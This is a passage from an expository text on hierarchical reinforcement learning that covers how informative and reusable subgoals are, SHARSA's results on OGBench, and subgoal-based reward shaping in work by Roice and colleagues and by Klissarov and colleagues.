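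Another standard is that a subgoal should be informative, so that its value clearly shows whether the agent is on the right route. Distant subgoals are the most informative. In the same example, with subgoals 50 squares away, the higher level almost never errs, but the lower policy goes the wrong way 39% of the time. The final goal is the most informative subgoal, and choosing it turns the hierarchy back into a flat agent.

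Reusable subgoals, such as doorways, serve many tasks. Moving a cube is also a highly reusable skill, and each of the five goals on the table with eight cubes consists of such moves. Yet after a million training steps, SHARSA reached the first goal 93% of the time and the other four almost never. Even with reusable skills, the higher controller still has to learn how to combine them.

Roice, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *A New View on Planning in Online Reinforcement Learning*, judge subgoals by how much they help with planning. Their agent computes values for only a handful of subgoals, which takes little computation, and uses them to estimate a value v(s) for nearby states. It then adds γv(s′) − v(s) to the reward for each step, which gives it a bonus for moving towards a promising region and a penalty for moving away. The agent doesn't have to visit any subgoal, so it avoids the detours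 it would make if it could only travel from one subgoal to another. With γ = 1, the added rewards around any loop sum to zero, so the agent can't gain extra reward by going in circles.

This made learning faster in a grid with four rooms and in a game where a ball has to get past obstacles. With a neural network, though, the agent at first settled on a worse policy, because some bonuses were ten times as large as the ordinary reward. Shrinking or capping the bonuses fixed this. Roice and colleagues also found that very badly placed subgoals can harm performance. They chose the subgoals themselves and trained the models of how to reach them beforehand, so the speedup doesn't account for the work of either step.

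Klissarov and colleagues stress that subgoals have to save an agent enough on later tasks to make up for the effort of finding them. If finding a set of subgoals takes 5 million steps and saves 1 million on every later task, the agent needs five later tasks to make up for those steps. The agent may also use more computing time to reduce the experience it needs, so whether finding subgoals is worthwhile depends on which of the two is scarce.

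The offline tests avoid most of this difficulty because the recordings already contain useful behaviour. In OGBench's recordings, the humanoid walks to random places using a policy that can already walk, and the robot arm follows a script for picking up and putting down cubes. HIQL and SHARSA take their subgoals from a fixed number of steps ahead in these recordings, and a person chose that number too.
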